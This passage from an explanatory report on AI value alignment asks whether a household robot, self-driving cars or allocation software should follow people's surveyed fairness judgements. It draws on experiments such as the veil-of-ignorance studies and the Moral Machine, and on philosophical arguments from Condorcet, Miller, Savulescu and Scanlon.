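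Even the vitamin answers don't fit a single $\alpha$. When Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, maximin leaves Jones with two grapefruit and cuts the total from about 1,309 milligrams to about 400. Support for maximin fell to 38%, yet anyone with an $\alpha$ above about 4.4, including everyone above 7, should still choose it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel point out that maximin keeps cutting Jones's share as Smith's metabolism gets worse, although nothing about Jones has changed. People may think there is a limit to what Jones owes Smith, and no member of the $\alpha$ family includes such a limit.

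A household robot therefore needs more than a table of utilities. One child may refuse peanuts because of an allergy and another because she dislikes them, and people would probably want the robot to give the allergy more weight even if both children report the same number. Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider it a major shortcoming that none of the rules they tested can distinguish needs from tastes. Labelling each preference as a "need" or a "taste" would help, but they doubt that anyone can always apply the labels. They mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, and a parent's veganism is at least as hard to classify.

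### Which way does the veil of ignorance push people?

Experiments with a veil of ignorance seem to contradict each other. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had groups agree on a principle that would determine their own pay, without knowing which income class they would belong to. The groups favoured the highest overall income above a floor. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. These groups favoured the same principle even more heavily, though their answers depended on which language model they ran on.

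*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 people. Participants who first reasoned behind a veil of ignorance later made more utilitarian choices in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real donation to one of two charities.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, found that people were more likely to favour the worst-off when they did not know their own position. Participants harvested trees in a computer game alongside three other players, who were really bots. Some positions had far more productive fields than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already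 had good fields. In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high for participants who did not know their position as for those who did. In two larger studies, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high.

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the experimenters gave people different problems. In dilemmas about medical emergencies and self-driving cars, people typically choose between saving many lives and saving few. Someone who could be any of the people involved has a better chance of surviving if the larger group is saved. The worst-off person dies either way, so maximin ranks the options equally, while leximin ranks saving the larger group higher, as the sum rule does. Choosing "the greater good" in such a dilemma is therefore no evidence against giving priority to the worst-off. In the tree game, people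 have to decide whether to help the worst-off player even though doing so lowers the total.

The studies also offered different options. Weidinger and colleagues offered two principles, and neither guaranteed everyone a minimum and then sought the highest total, which is what Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups wanted. Participants who wanted the same had to choose another principle, and helping the disadvantaged may have seemed closer to it.

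The comparison group also matters. Gates and colleagues found that participants who might be either guest followed maximin less often than participants who played a manager with no stake. Weidinger and colleagues compared people behind the veil with people who knew their own position, some of whom stood to gain from the principle that collected the most trees. Both results can hold, since people who don't know their position may care more about the worst-off than people looking after their own harvest do, but less than people with nothing to win or lose.

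People's judgements of what is fair can change a lot when they know their own position. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked participants which policy for scarce ventilators they would prefer if they did not know whether they were younger or older. In studies of 414 and 1,276 people, this question made participants more favourable to saving younger patients and reversed older participants' opposition. An ordinary survey of older people would have recorded that opposition as a judgement about fairness, though much of it seems to have been self-interest.

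People who choose behind the veil to help the disadvantaged also seem more likely to stick with that choice. After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Some had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now gain by switching. In one of the larger studies, 66% of these participants kept their principle if they had chosen it behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their position. The veil did not make people stick to their choices in general. Among participants who had chosen to collect the most trees and would now gain by switching, 29% kept their principle if they had chosen it behind the veil, compared with 33% if they had known their position.

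In the tree game, unlike the drinks experiment, attitudes to risk seem to explain little of what people chose. How often participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in the first study, and their attitudes to risk for 6.5%. One participant wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." But people gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just picked the principle that helps the disadvantaged will naturally call it "fair".

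The wording of the principles may also matter. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only the bar charts, they found no significant effect of the veil. However, that study had 235 participants, and judging by the precision of the larger studies, a sample this size would often miss an effect as big as theirs. The result therefore does not establish whether people were responding to the outcomes or to the phrase "most disadvantaged".

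### Leaving out an answer

In the Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars that Moore and colleagues drew on, participants had to choose which of two groups a car should spare in a crash. Awad and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, collected almost 40 million of these decisions from people around the world and reported, among other findings, a preference for sparing people of higher social status. Bigman and Gray (2020) objected in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* that participants could not say that the car should treat people equally. When they added that answer, most people chose it for characteristics such as sex and social status.

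Both results can be right. Suppose 90 people out of 100 want the car to ignore social status, and the other 10 want it to spare the person of higher status. If the 90 have to pick someone, they may split evenly, so that 55 people in the survey would spare the higher-status person and 45 would spare the other. This looks like a mild preference for status across the whole population. Millions more answers would make the 55% more precise, but they would not reveal that 90 people wanted the car to ignore status.

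The two-answer question is still useful. A car that is about to hit one of two people can't follow the instruction "treat them equally" until somebody translates it into an action, such as staying in lane or choosing at random. If those options are unavailable, it may help to know which person people would lean towards sparing. But it would be a mistake to interpret that leaning as a wish for the car to discriminate.

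The drinks experiment also left out an answer of this kind. If the manager tosses a coin between cup 3 and cup 4, guest A can expect 8 and guest B can expect 6.5. Cup 2 gives them 5 and 8. Whichever guest does worse can expect more from the coin toss, so some people who chose cup 2 might have preferred it. Others would object that one guest still ends up with a drink she hardly likes. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports that people choosing between two patients express indecision when they have an option such as flipping a coin, while language models rarely do.

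Guidance on what to consider can also change people's judgements of fairness. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) described an employment agency that uses an algorithm to allocate places in a job-coaching programme, and asked people to choose a measure of how fairly it treats Black and white job seekers. The algorithm looks much fairer by some measures than by others. Its predictions were correct for 77% of white and 72% of Black job seekers, a gap of 5 points. But 69% of all white job seekers received a place and benefited from it, compared with 46% of Black job seekers, a gap of 23 points. People given guidance on how to weigh the consequences for each group and on who deserved a place chose different measures from people given none. Kandul and colleagues regard the guided choices as better informed, which they may be, but the guidance also raised cost-effectiveness as a possible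 justification for inequality, so it's hard to tell how far it informed people and how far it steered them.

### Asking the same person again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions came up repeatedly, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. The larger of the two studies included 52 participants who had answered enough questions.

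In cases where nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. They were less consistent on controversial cases. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Answers split 53% to 47%, and on average people gave their usual answer 86% of the time.

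The 86% figure is far above what random answers would produce. A person who tossed a coin at each of 20 showings would match her own more frequent answer about 59% of the time, because one answer nearly always comes up more often by luck. But a person who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers in two separate surveys about 24% of the time. (The 59% and 24% figures assume that each answer is independent of the others.) A designer who asks each question once, as most do, will therefore collect quite a few answers that the same people would not repeat.

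People did not give inconsistent answers just because they were rushing. On the controversial cases, they took longer when they went against their usual choice. In the case with the 53–47 split, for example, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. When Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, participants changed it less than 2% of the time. People's answers varied most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

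Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025). On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when more considerations conflicted.

Both teams also looked for changes in how people decide. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the study with 52 people, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. This comparison misleadingly suggests that people differ from themselves almost as much as from strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the same-person models used only one session each and so had much less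 data. When Boerstler and colleagues generated answers from a fixed rule, models from separate sessions still agreed only 89% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement within a person could come from the fitting.

Keswani and colleagues found that many of the steadier participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. These people may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or they may have been working out what they really thought. A designer should ignore the later answers if people were tired, but give them more weight than the earlier ones if people were working out their views. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which it was from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

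The drift also makes people harder to predict. For participants whose answers and models were both relatively unstable, a model trained on their own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest participants. That error rate usually rose as they answered more questions after training. These changes happened within days or weeks. In an interview with Nautilus, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, who worked on the tree-game study, said that views on AI are likely to change over time and would have to be gathered repeatedly.

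### Different people and larger groups

Most of these experiments used participants who were easy to recruit. Gates and colleagues cite an experiment by Engelmann and Strobel (2004) in which the person choosing had a fixed payment, much like the disinterested manager in their own study. Engelmann and Strobel found that concern for the total and for the worst-off explained people's choices better than inequality aversion did. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) replied that the participants were students of economics and business, and that people from other fields cared much less about the total.

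Economists do not always judge differently from other people, however. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave the first vitamin question to professional economists and graduate students in the United States and Israel, and their answers were almost identical to those of the other respondents. Perhaps training in economics affects how people divide money more than how they divide something others need for their health.

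Differences between countries are harder to attribute to training. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås and colleagues asked people in 60 countries, who had no stake in the outcome, whether to redistribute pay between two workers. In most countries, people accepted more inequality when pay depended on performance than when it depended on luck, but how much they accepted varied a good deal between countries. A designer who measured fairness judgements in one country would have little reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere.

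Much less is known about how people judge cases that affect many. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of lay attitudes to rationing intensive care for newborns, found that an overwhelming majority would send a lifeboat to save five people rather than one, although some egalitarian philosophers have argued for tossing a coin. This shows that numbers matter to people, but not whether they favour the sum rule or leximin, since both recommend saving the five.

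A better test would set a small benefit for many people against a larger loss for one. Suppose one drink gives every guest 5, and another gives one guest 4 and everyone else 8. According to the formula, with two guests, anyone whose $\alpha$ is above about 3.3 serves the drink that gives everyone 5. The threshold rises to about 5.6 with three guests and about 22 with a hundred. So a person with a constant $\alpha$ of 4 would protect the unlucky guest in a group of two but not in a group of three. If people still protect the unlucky guest when there are three, many of them must have a higher $\alpha$ than the two-guest choice requires. The experiments with two guests provide very little evidence about how far a system that serves thousands of people should protect one of them.

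### Do people judge machines differently?

Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between what people wanted from a human manager and from a robot. Myers and Everett (2025) studied the related question of how much people trust moral advice from AI. In four studies, people trusted artificial advisers less than human ones and expected the artificial ones to be more utilitarian. They also trusted both human and artificial advisers less for giving utilitarian advice.

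This suggests that people expect machines to judge differently from humans, but not that people want machines to do so. If anything, it gives designers a reason not to assume that people will accept the sum rule from a machine just because they think of machines as calculating. But giving advice differs from acting, so trust in an adviser is only indirect evidence of what people would want a robot to cook.

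### Noise, context and disagreement

A designer who finds that answers vary needs to know why before deciding what to do. Some of the variation is noise, meaning that the same person answers the same question differently for no reason she would stand by. The designer can reduce this noise by asking the question several times and taking the majority answer. If a person departs from her usual answer 14% of the time and her lapses are independent, the majority of five answers will differ from her usual one only about 2% of the time. Repetition won't produce a clear answer from someone who is really torn, and the designer should then record a tie instead of whichever patient that person happened to pick.

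Averaging people's judgements is a mistake when they are responding sensibly to context. Pooling the first two fruit questions with equal weight would give 55% support for maximin, which describes neither the people dividing vitamins (82%) nor those dividing treats (28%). The system needs to know what the fruit is for and apply the judgement that fits. But some things that change people's answers should not change what the system does. A designer can look for these by showing a person both versions together and asking whether she still wants to treat them differently. She might well defend giving more weight to vitamins than to treats, but she would struggle to defend a choice that changed because the patients had swapped sides on the screen. Nobody in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's study saw both versions, so we don't know how many people would defend the difference.

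People disagree when they have answered carefully about the same case and still want different things. More data will measure this disagreement more precisely but won't remove it, so somebody has to decide how to act despite it. A designer who questioned a language model instead of people would see far less disagreement than there is. Across 14 kidney cases, Dickerson and colleagues found that 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the answers from eight language models.

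A 53–47 split in a single survey could come from a divided population or from one in which everybody is undecided. Boerstler and colleagues could distinguish the two because they asked participants the same question repeatedly. If all the participants had been undecided about the two patients, they would have matched their own usual answers around 59% of the time, but they did so 86% of the time. Most of them had a fairly steady view about who should get the kidney, and those views conflicted.

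## Does a common judgement of fairness give a reason to act on it?

Some disagreements about fairness remain however much people are questioned, but people also agree on a good deal. Most people who play the hotel manager serve cup 2, and few would choose cup 1, which leaves both guests worse off. Suppose further surveys confirmed this with other people, other drinks and plenty of time to think. The manager would then know what people consider fair, but she could still ask why their opinion should affect what she does.

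In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object to giving an AI system its values purely by observing what people value, because a description of people's opinions doesn't imply anything about what the system ought to do. The fact that most people would serve cup 2 doesn't imply that the robot should serve it, however many people answer the survey.

A common judgement that something is fair doesn't logically imply that an AI system should act on it. A thermometer reading doesn't logically imply that a patient has a fever either, but doctors act on it because they have a further reason to trust thermometers. The argument from common judgements therefore needs another premise. There are at least four candidates: people may be good judges of what is fair, they may be owed a decision they can accept, the system may need their authorisation to exercise power over them,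 or they may refuse to use a system they find unfair. Each premise would justify a different use of their judgements.

### A majority of judges

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. It assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, by the same amount, and that the judges' errors are independent. The majority is then more reliable than any single judge, and its reliability increases with the size of the group. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time:

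$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98 .$$

If fairness works like this, a designer who is right 60% of the time should trust the majority of 101 ordinary people over her own opinion. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same formula makes the majority right about 2% of the time. Taking a majority amplifies whatever tendency the judges have, and a survey can't show which tendency that is. In the drinks experiment, maximin best described 30 of the 36 people who played the manager. This is what one would expect whether maximin is the right rule and people recognise it five times out of six, or it is the wrong rule and people mistake it for the right one just as often.

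Independence also requires more than judges not influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that such judges can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence or think in the same concepts. Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, and only 20% of the time on the fifth, which misleads nearly everyone. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 will almost always be right about the first four questions and wrong about the fifth, so it is right 80% of the time instead of the 98% it would reach if the judges' errors were independent, and adding more judges would not raise that figure.

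Still, 80% is better than 60%. Conitzer similarly argues in *Social Choice for Moral AI* that a machine that learns from people will at best reach the current human level of moral decision-making. It might still do better than any individual, because voting removes individual errors, though not shared ones.

One might also deny that there is a right answer for the judges to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote, but this can be a standard that a society has already settled on and need not be a moral fact independent of human beings. Someone who thinks that choosing between cups 2 and 3 is a matter of taste must reject the argument from evidence altogether. She must also give up the claim that the sum rule is correct and the public is mistaken about it.

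If the argument works, it supports using a common judgement as evidence. A majority that is right 80% of the time gives the manager a good reason to lean towards cup 2. But the argument does not justify building a robot that can consider nothing else, because the robot would repeat the shared mistake every time the fifth kind of question came up.

### Where the judgements come from

Some philosophers doubt that people's moral judgements are even moderately reliable. In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), Peter Singer suggested that our intuitive moral judgements probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups to survive. In that case, he wrote, "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) discuss his argument in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and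 controversial novel technologies*.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, supports a similar conclusion with experiments. People are much less willing to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to drop him in front of it by throwing a switch. One person dies and five survive either way, so people seem to be responding partly to the physical force. Hardly anyone who thinks about it would say that pushing him by hand makes so large a moral difference. If the physical force produces the judgement, the judgement is weak evidence that the act is wrong.

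Arguments of this kind are called debunking arguments. If one succeeds, people would have made the judgement whether or not it was true, so the fact that they make it is no evidence for it. In Condorcet's terms, each judge then has a 50% chance of being right, and a majority of 101 is no more likely to be right than a coin toss. The public's view would be evidence for the opposite view only if there were also reason to think the process behind it leads people away from the truth.

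A debunking story alone shouldn't count for much, because it's as easy to invent one for the sum rule as for the choice of cup 2. For cup 2, the story might be that people's ancestors lived in small groups where a hungry neighbour was dangerous, so a habit of looking after whoever had least spread. Greene's argument is better because he can point to something that changes people's answers and that they would not defend. The last section described a few such effects, but nobody has shown that any of them explains the choice of cup 2.

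Savulescu and colleagues reply that ethical theory has the same weakness. Most, and arguably all, ethical theories rest on somebody's intuitions, and philosophers' intuitions also change with the framing of a question. A policymaker who ignored the public and consulted theory would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that some moral judgements have a rational basis and don't merely express evolved feeling. The most likely example is the judgement that one person's good matters as much as another's. But every welfare rule in the drinks example already treats the two guests alike, so agreeing on this judgement isn't enough to decide which cup the manager should serve.

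Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, has a related worry. He suspects that human morality is partly a competition for status between people and between groups, and points out that people have committed atrocities in its name. Anonymous participants choosing a drink for imaginary guests have little status to win, but habits they picked up in public may affect their private answers. If so, their errors will mostly lean towards whatever answer looks admirable, and a majority vote won't remove them. Dai's worry is most serious when a judgement becomes the system's objective, because the system could go on enforcing views that prevailed because they brought prestige at the time of the survey.

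### Could people's judgements make something fair?

So far, this report has treated people's judgements as evidence about fairness, which can be mistaken. The political philosopher David Miller thinks that they do more than this. *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018), an exchange between Miller and four critics, uses a distinction that the philosopher Adam Swift discussed in 2003. On an epistemic view, public opinion helps us find out what justice requires. On a constitutive view, public opinion, once corrected for certain mistakes, is part of what makes something just. If the constitutive view is right, what people think and what is fair can differ much less, because what is fair depends partly on what people think.

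Miller's own theory uses different principles for different relationships. *Are the people thinking what Miller's thinking?* (Ulas, 2018) summarises it as saying that people in a close community such as a family should distribute things by need, people who cooperate for mutual advantage by desert, and citizens equally. Miller argues that these principles underlie ordinary beliefs, and he tests the theory partly against surveys. If he is right, a family's cooking robot and a company's scheduling system should apply different rules, even to the same table of utilities.

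An obvious difficulty is that in some societies most people have approved of slavery. Miller can't say that this made slavery just, so he has to correct public opinion before using it. Alice Baderin, in her part of the exchange, borrows an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. We check a watch's batteries because the time is independent of the watch. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and we would have no reason to check them. Similarly, someone who screens public judgements for bias seems to assume that there is a right answer independent of those judgements.

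Miller answers that people's views can be corrected using their own deeper principles, so people who apply a principle badly can be wrong by their own standards. Baderin objects that many people often start with a conclusion and look for arguments to support it, rather than reasoning from principles to cases. In one British study, participants opposed inheritance tax because it takes money from those who have worked hard for it. When interviewers pointed out that the heirs had not earned the money, participants kept their conclusion and found another reason, such as that the family as a whole deserved it. In cases like this, there may be no deeper principle with which to correct the judgement.

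Ulas adds that survey data can't confirm Miller's theory as firmly as Miller needs. When respondents disagree, Miller can say that they share his principles but disagree about which relationship is involved. But they could give the same answers if they disagreed about the principles themselves. Ulas also asks what authority justice has over someone who doesn't share the majority's view, if that view is what makes something just.

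In his reply to Baderin and colleagues, Miller argues against the idea that philosophers can work out what justice means by reflection alone. Philosophers disagree with each other, and they aren't typical of the public. In a 1999 American survey, 80% of philosophers called themselves liberal, compared with 18% of the public. Miller also suspects that philosophers adjust their intuitions to fit theories they already hold. Few of them give desert the importance that most people do, possibly because they have already decided that nobody is responsible enough for anything to deserve it.

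This is a good argument for consulting the public, but it works equally well on the epistemic view. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, makes a proposal of that kind, which would use the public's judgements about particular cases but not the general principles people profess. A judgement about a case can't support a principle it was derived from, and people who have never studied philosophy are less likely to have derived their judgements from a theory. People's principles, by contrast, are often vague or inconsistent with their own choices. She cites a study by Freiman and Nichols in which people denied that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents but, when they read about a concrete case, said that the more talented person did deserve them.

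For a designer, this means paying more attention to which cup people choose than to what they say about fairness in general. The constitutive view, if it were true, would do the most to justify using people's judgements as an objective, but only their corrected judgements, which no survey measures directly.

### Reflective equilibrium with public judgements

Philosophers correct their judgements with a standard method that Rawls developed. They compare their judgements about cases with general principles, and revise whichever seems less credible until the two support each other. The result is called a reflective equilibrium. Suppose the manager accepts the sum rule, but is then troubled to find that it requires her to leave one guest with almost nothing whenever the other gains more than the first loses. She may revise the rule, or decide after thinking about it that her discomfort was a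 mistake.

This method normally uses one person's judgements. In *From public preferences to ethical policy*, Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019) proposed a version for public preferences about self-driving cars. They argued that these preferences should inform the design only after screening for bias, and only to the degree that they match major ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail in their longer 2021 paper. Researchers first discard answers that depend on wording, order or mood, and check that participants understood the question and had time to reflect. Policymakers then work with experts and members of the public to compare the remaining judgements with theories that moral philosophers take seriously. Each theory that agrees with a judgement adds to its support. If most reasonable theories reject a judgement, policymakers should dismiss it,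 however popular it is.

In Rawls's method, individual philosophers keep revising their theories until they have one consistent set. Savulescu and colleagues only want a defensible policy on a specific question, so they leave the theories as they are and look for overlap between them.

In the drinks example, policymakers could have dismissed the judgement if most people had chosen cup 1, since the theories that recommend the sum rule, the Nash product and maximin all reject making both guests worse off. The choice between cups 2 and 3 is harder, because a utilitarian would serve cup 3 and a follower of Rawls who applied maximin to drinks would serve cup 2. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a judgement that some theories support and others reject. But their guidance would favour cup 2, since they say that public attitudes should count for much more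 when reasonable theories disagree, and that policymakers can give more weight to theories that reflect the public's views.

This is a sensible way of breaking a tie, but it counts some of the evidence twice. Philosophers built many of these theories partly to fit common intuitions, so a theory's agreement with public opinion isn't fully independent evidence. The result also depends on which theories are on the list. If policymakers simply counted the theories in favour, adding a second theory that resembles utilitarianism would make cup 3 count as fairer, though it shouldn't.

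### Tooth caps and appendectomies in Oregon

Around 1990, Oregon tried to set priorities for publicly funded medical care, and people's reactions to the result exposed a problem with its formula. A state commission ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. It divided each treatment's cost by its expected benefit, which was the gain in quality of life (on a scale from 0 to 1) multiplied by the number of years the gain would last. Hadorn reported in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) that the first list, released in May 1990, placed tooth caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, and splints for jaw-joint problems just above appendectomies, even though an ectopic pregnancy or a burst appendix can kill.

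Hadorn's figures show how this happened. A tooth cap cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years. The surgery cost $4,015 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. The price of one operation would pay for about 105 tooth caps, which would together produce about 34 years' worth of full quality of life, the same as the operation. The formula applies the sum rule to a budget, so it treats 105 tooth caps as equal in value to saving one woman's life.

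Hardly anyone accepted this. The commission abandoned the ranking and built a new one from broad categories of care, with treatments that prevent death and restore full health at the top. Hadorn blamed the first ranking's failure on the conflict between cost-effectiveness and the "rule of rescue", people's strong sense that they must save an identifiable person whose life is in danger.

People's judgement was useful here as evidence that something was wrong, but it didn't show what. The mistake could have been adding up small benefits until they outweighed a life, or using crude estimates of costs and benefits in the formula. Someone who still believed in the sum rule could also say that people had compared one tooth cap with one operation and forgotten about the other 104 patients. A common judgement used as evidence therefore gives a designer a reason to re-examine her formula, but she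 has to investigate further to find out what is wrong.

The commission had consulted the public before it published the list, taking its quality-of-life scores partly from a telephone survey of about a thousand residents. So people rejected a ranking that used their own answers. Asking people how bad each symptom is and then calculating a ranking with a formula is very different from asking them which patient should come first.

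### Personal features in Germany

In 2017, the German federal transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving published rules that conflict with judgements many people express in surveys. If an accident is unavoidable, the rules strictly prohibit "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also forbid cars to sacrifice people who had no part in creating the danger, though the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. In the Moral Machine survey, by contrast, millions of people made distinctions by age, sex and fitness.

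The commission seems clearly right about sex. Savulescu and colleagues compare the survey with Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist ethics and find that sex is not a reason to save one person over another under any of the three. Age is more difficult. A Kantian who holds that everyone's dignity is equal will ignore it, but a utilitarian will usually save the younger person, who has more life ahead. A contractualist who doesn't know which of the two people she will be might also prefer to save the younger one, at least when the age difference is large. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that saving a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old may be justified, but that a coin toss may be better between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

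The German rule may also conflict less with public opinion than it seems to. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most chose it for sex and social status, which agrees with the rule. Savulescu and colleagues accepted the original survey as fairly robust because words and pictures produced the same results. But neither version offered equal treatment as an answer, so comparing them couldn't show whether leaving it out had affected the results.

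In Oregon, a common judgement gave officials a reason to doubt a principle, while in Germany a principle gave officials a reason to exclude some common judgements. The two cases are compatible if judgements count as evidence, which can be strong in one case and weak in another. They would be hard to reconcile if a system's objective were to follow people's judgements. Such a system would avoid Oregon's ranking, but it would also save women before men if survey respondents favoured that.

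### A decision people can accept

Guest B can complain about cup 2. He would have had 11 from cup 3, but he gets 8 so that guest A can have 5 instead of 4. Even if the manager is certain that cup 2 is right, she seems to owe him an explanation he could accept.

Decision-makers may have a reason to follow common judgements of fairness even if people aren't good at finding the truth. When a decision-maker imposes a burden on someone for another person's sake, she owes the person who bears it a justification he can accept. People can more easily accept a decision that fits standards they share. This gives her some reason to choose a decision that matches common judgements, even if another would be slightly better. Savulescu and colleagues similarly say that policymakers can justify a policy to more people when several ethical theories support it.

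But most people's acceptance doesn't help B if he is in the minority. People who don't bear the burden may find it very easy to accept. Savulescu and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's warning about the tyranny of prevailing opinion. A majority that thinks its own religion should come first will see nothing unfair in a robot that serves followers of that religion first.

The best reply is to ask B himself what would be fair, setting aside his wish for the larger drink. He may prefer cup 3 and still agree that a fair manager would serve cup 2. If so, he has accepted a decision that leaves him with less. This reply relies on what the affected people think rather than what most people think, and a survey of strangers is only a rough guide to the views of those affected.

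B may not agree, but the manager can't give every guest a veto, because A might veto cup 3 while B vetoes cup 2. In his version of contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon instead asks which principles people could reasonably reject, given the objections that others would have to the alternatives. B can object to cup 2 because he loses three units, and A can object to cup 3 because she loses one unit when she already has less. Reasonable people could disagree about which objection is stronger. But A can reasonably reject a rule that serves her less because of her religion.

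The argument therefore supports using people's judgements of fairness as a constraint. The system should avoid actions that some affected person could reasonably reject, and these judgements help to identify them. The argument gives little reason to choose the most popular of the remaining actions.

### Who authorised the system?

Doing what people would have wanted is different from having their permission. If a neighbour lets himself into the family's house and cooks a dinner that the child, the parent and everyone else consider fair, they can still object that nobody asked him to.

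Many people think that power over others is legitimate only if those others have authorised it in some way. An AI system that allocates hospital beds or school places has power of this kind, and even a household robot has a little. Following people's fairness judgements isn't enough to obtain their authorisation, as the example of the neighbour's dinner shows. Savulescu and colleagues note that a democratic law can be legitimate without public support if the public took part in the process that made it. They treat agreement with public preferences as a reason in a policy's favour that other reasons can outweigh.

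Expertise doesn't replace authorisation either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher David Estlund grants that some citizens may be better judges than others. He still rejects rule by the competent, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by them. Even if an AI company employed the world's best ethicists, users could still question the ethicists' authority to decide for them.

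People cannot practically vote on every drink or hospital bed. Conitzer describes a proposal by Kahng and colleagues called virtual democracy, in which a computer learns a model of each voter and uses the models' predictions as votes on each decision. These predictions may be accurate, but they do not have the authority of real votes, just as a good opinion poll cannot replace an election. They could have that authority if the people concerned agreed beforehand to be represented this way and could later withdraw their consent.

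Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. Authorising an AI system in one large vote can have this drawback. If people voted "yes" to fair hospital software, its designers still wouldn't know whether those voters wanted maximin.

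With proper authorisation, any of the three uses could be legitimate. A family could tell its robot to treat its members' views on fairness as advice, as limits or as something to maximise. It could also tell the robot to follow the sum rule and ignore what most people would say. So authorisation gives the designer a reason to ask those affected how the system should use their judgements, but no reason to match judgements that nobody has asked her to follow.

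### Systems that people refuse to use

The last argument is practical. A robot does no good in a cupboard, and people may put it there if they find its decisions unfair. This can matter even to a designer who thinks that maximin is a mistake. Serving cup 3 produces 15 units of enjoyment and serving cup 2 produces 13. If more than about 13% of the households that would keep a robot serving cup 2 would get rid of one serving cup 3, then cup 2 produces more enjoyment in total. A follower of the sum rule should then program the robot to serve cup 2. (The 13% is calculated from the drinks example, and assumes that a household without a robot gets nothing.)

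It's less clear that people reject systems because they judge them unfair. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey by the Moral Machine researchers in which 76% of participants said that self-driving cars should save the most lives. Participants rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50 out of 100, but only 19 for one that would sacrifice them. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives. A manufacturer that followed their judgement about what cars should do would therefore sell fewer cars than one that protected its buyers first.

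The argument is stronger when people help to design a system or depend on an institution they can't easily leave. Das (2022) reports in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that letting stakeholders build models of their own views, which then vote on a policy, increases buy-in. He also discusses organ transplants, where hospitals commonly give priority to the sickest patients even though treating others earlier might produce better results overall. One reason is that people would otherwise feel the system could abandon them, and that feeling is itself harmful.

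Governments can sometimes overcome resistance to a better system. Savulescu and colleagues suggest incentives, or even coercion, if people won't buy more ethical cars. This is sometimes reasonable, as with taxes and seat belts, but it requires the authorisation discussed in the previous argument.

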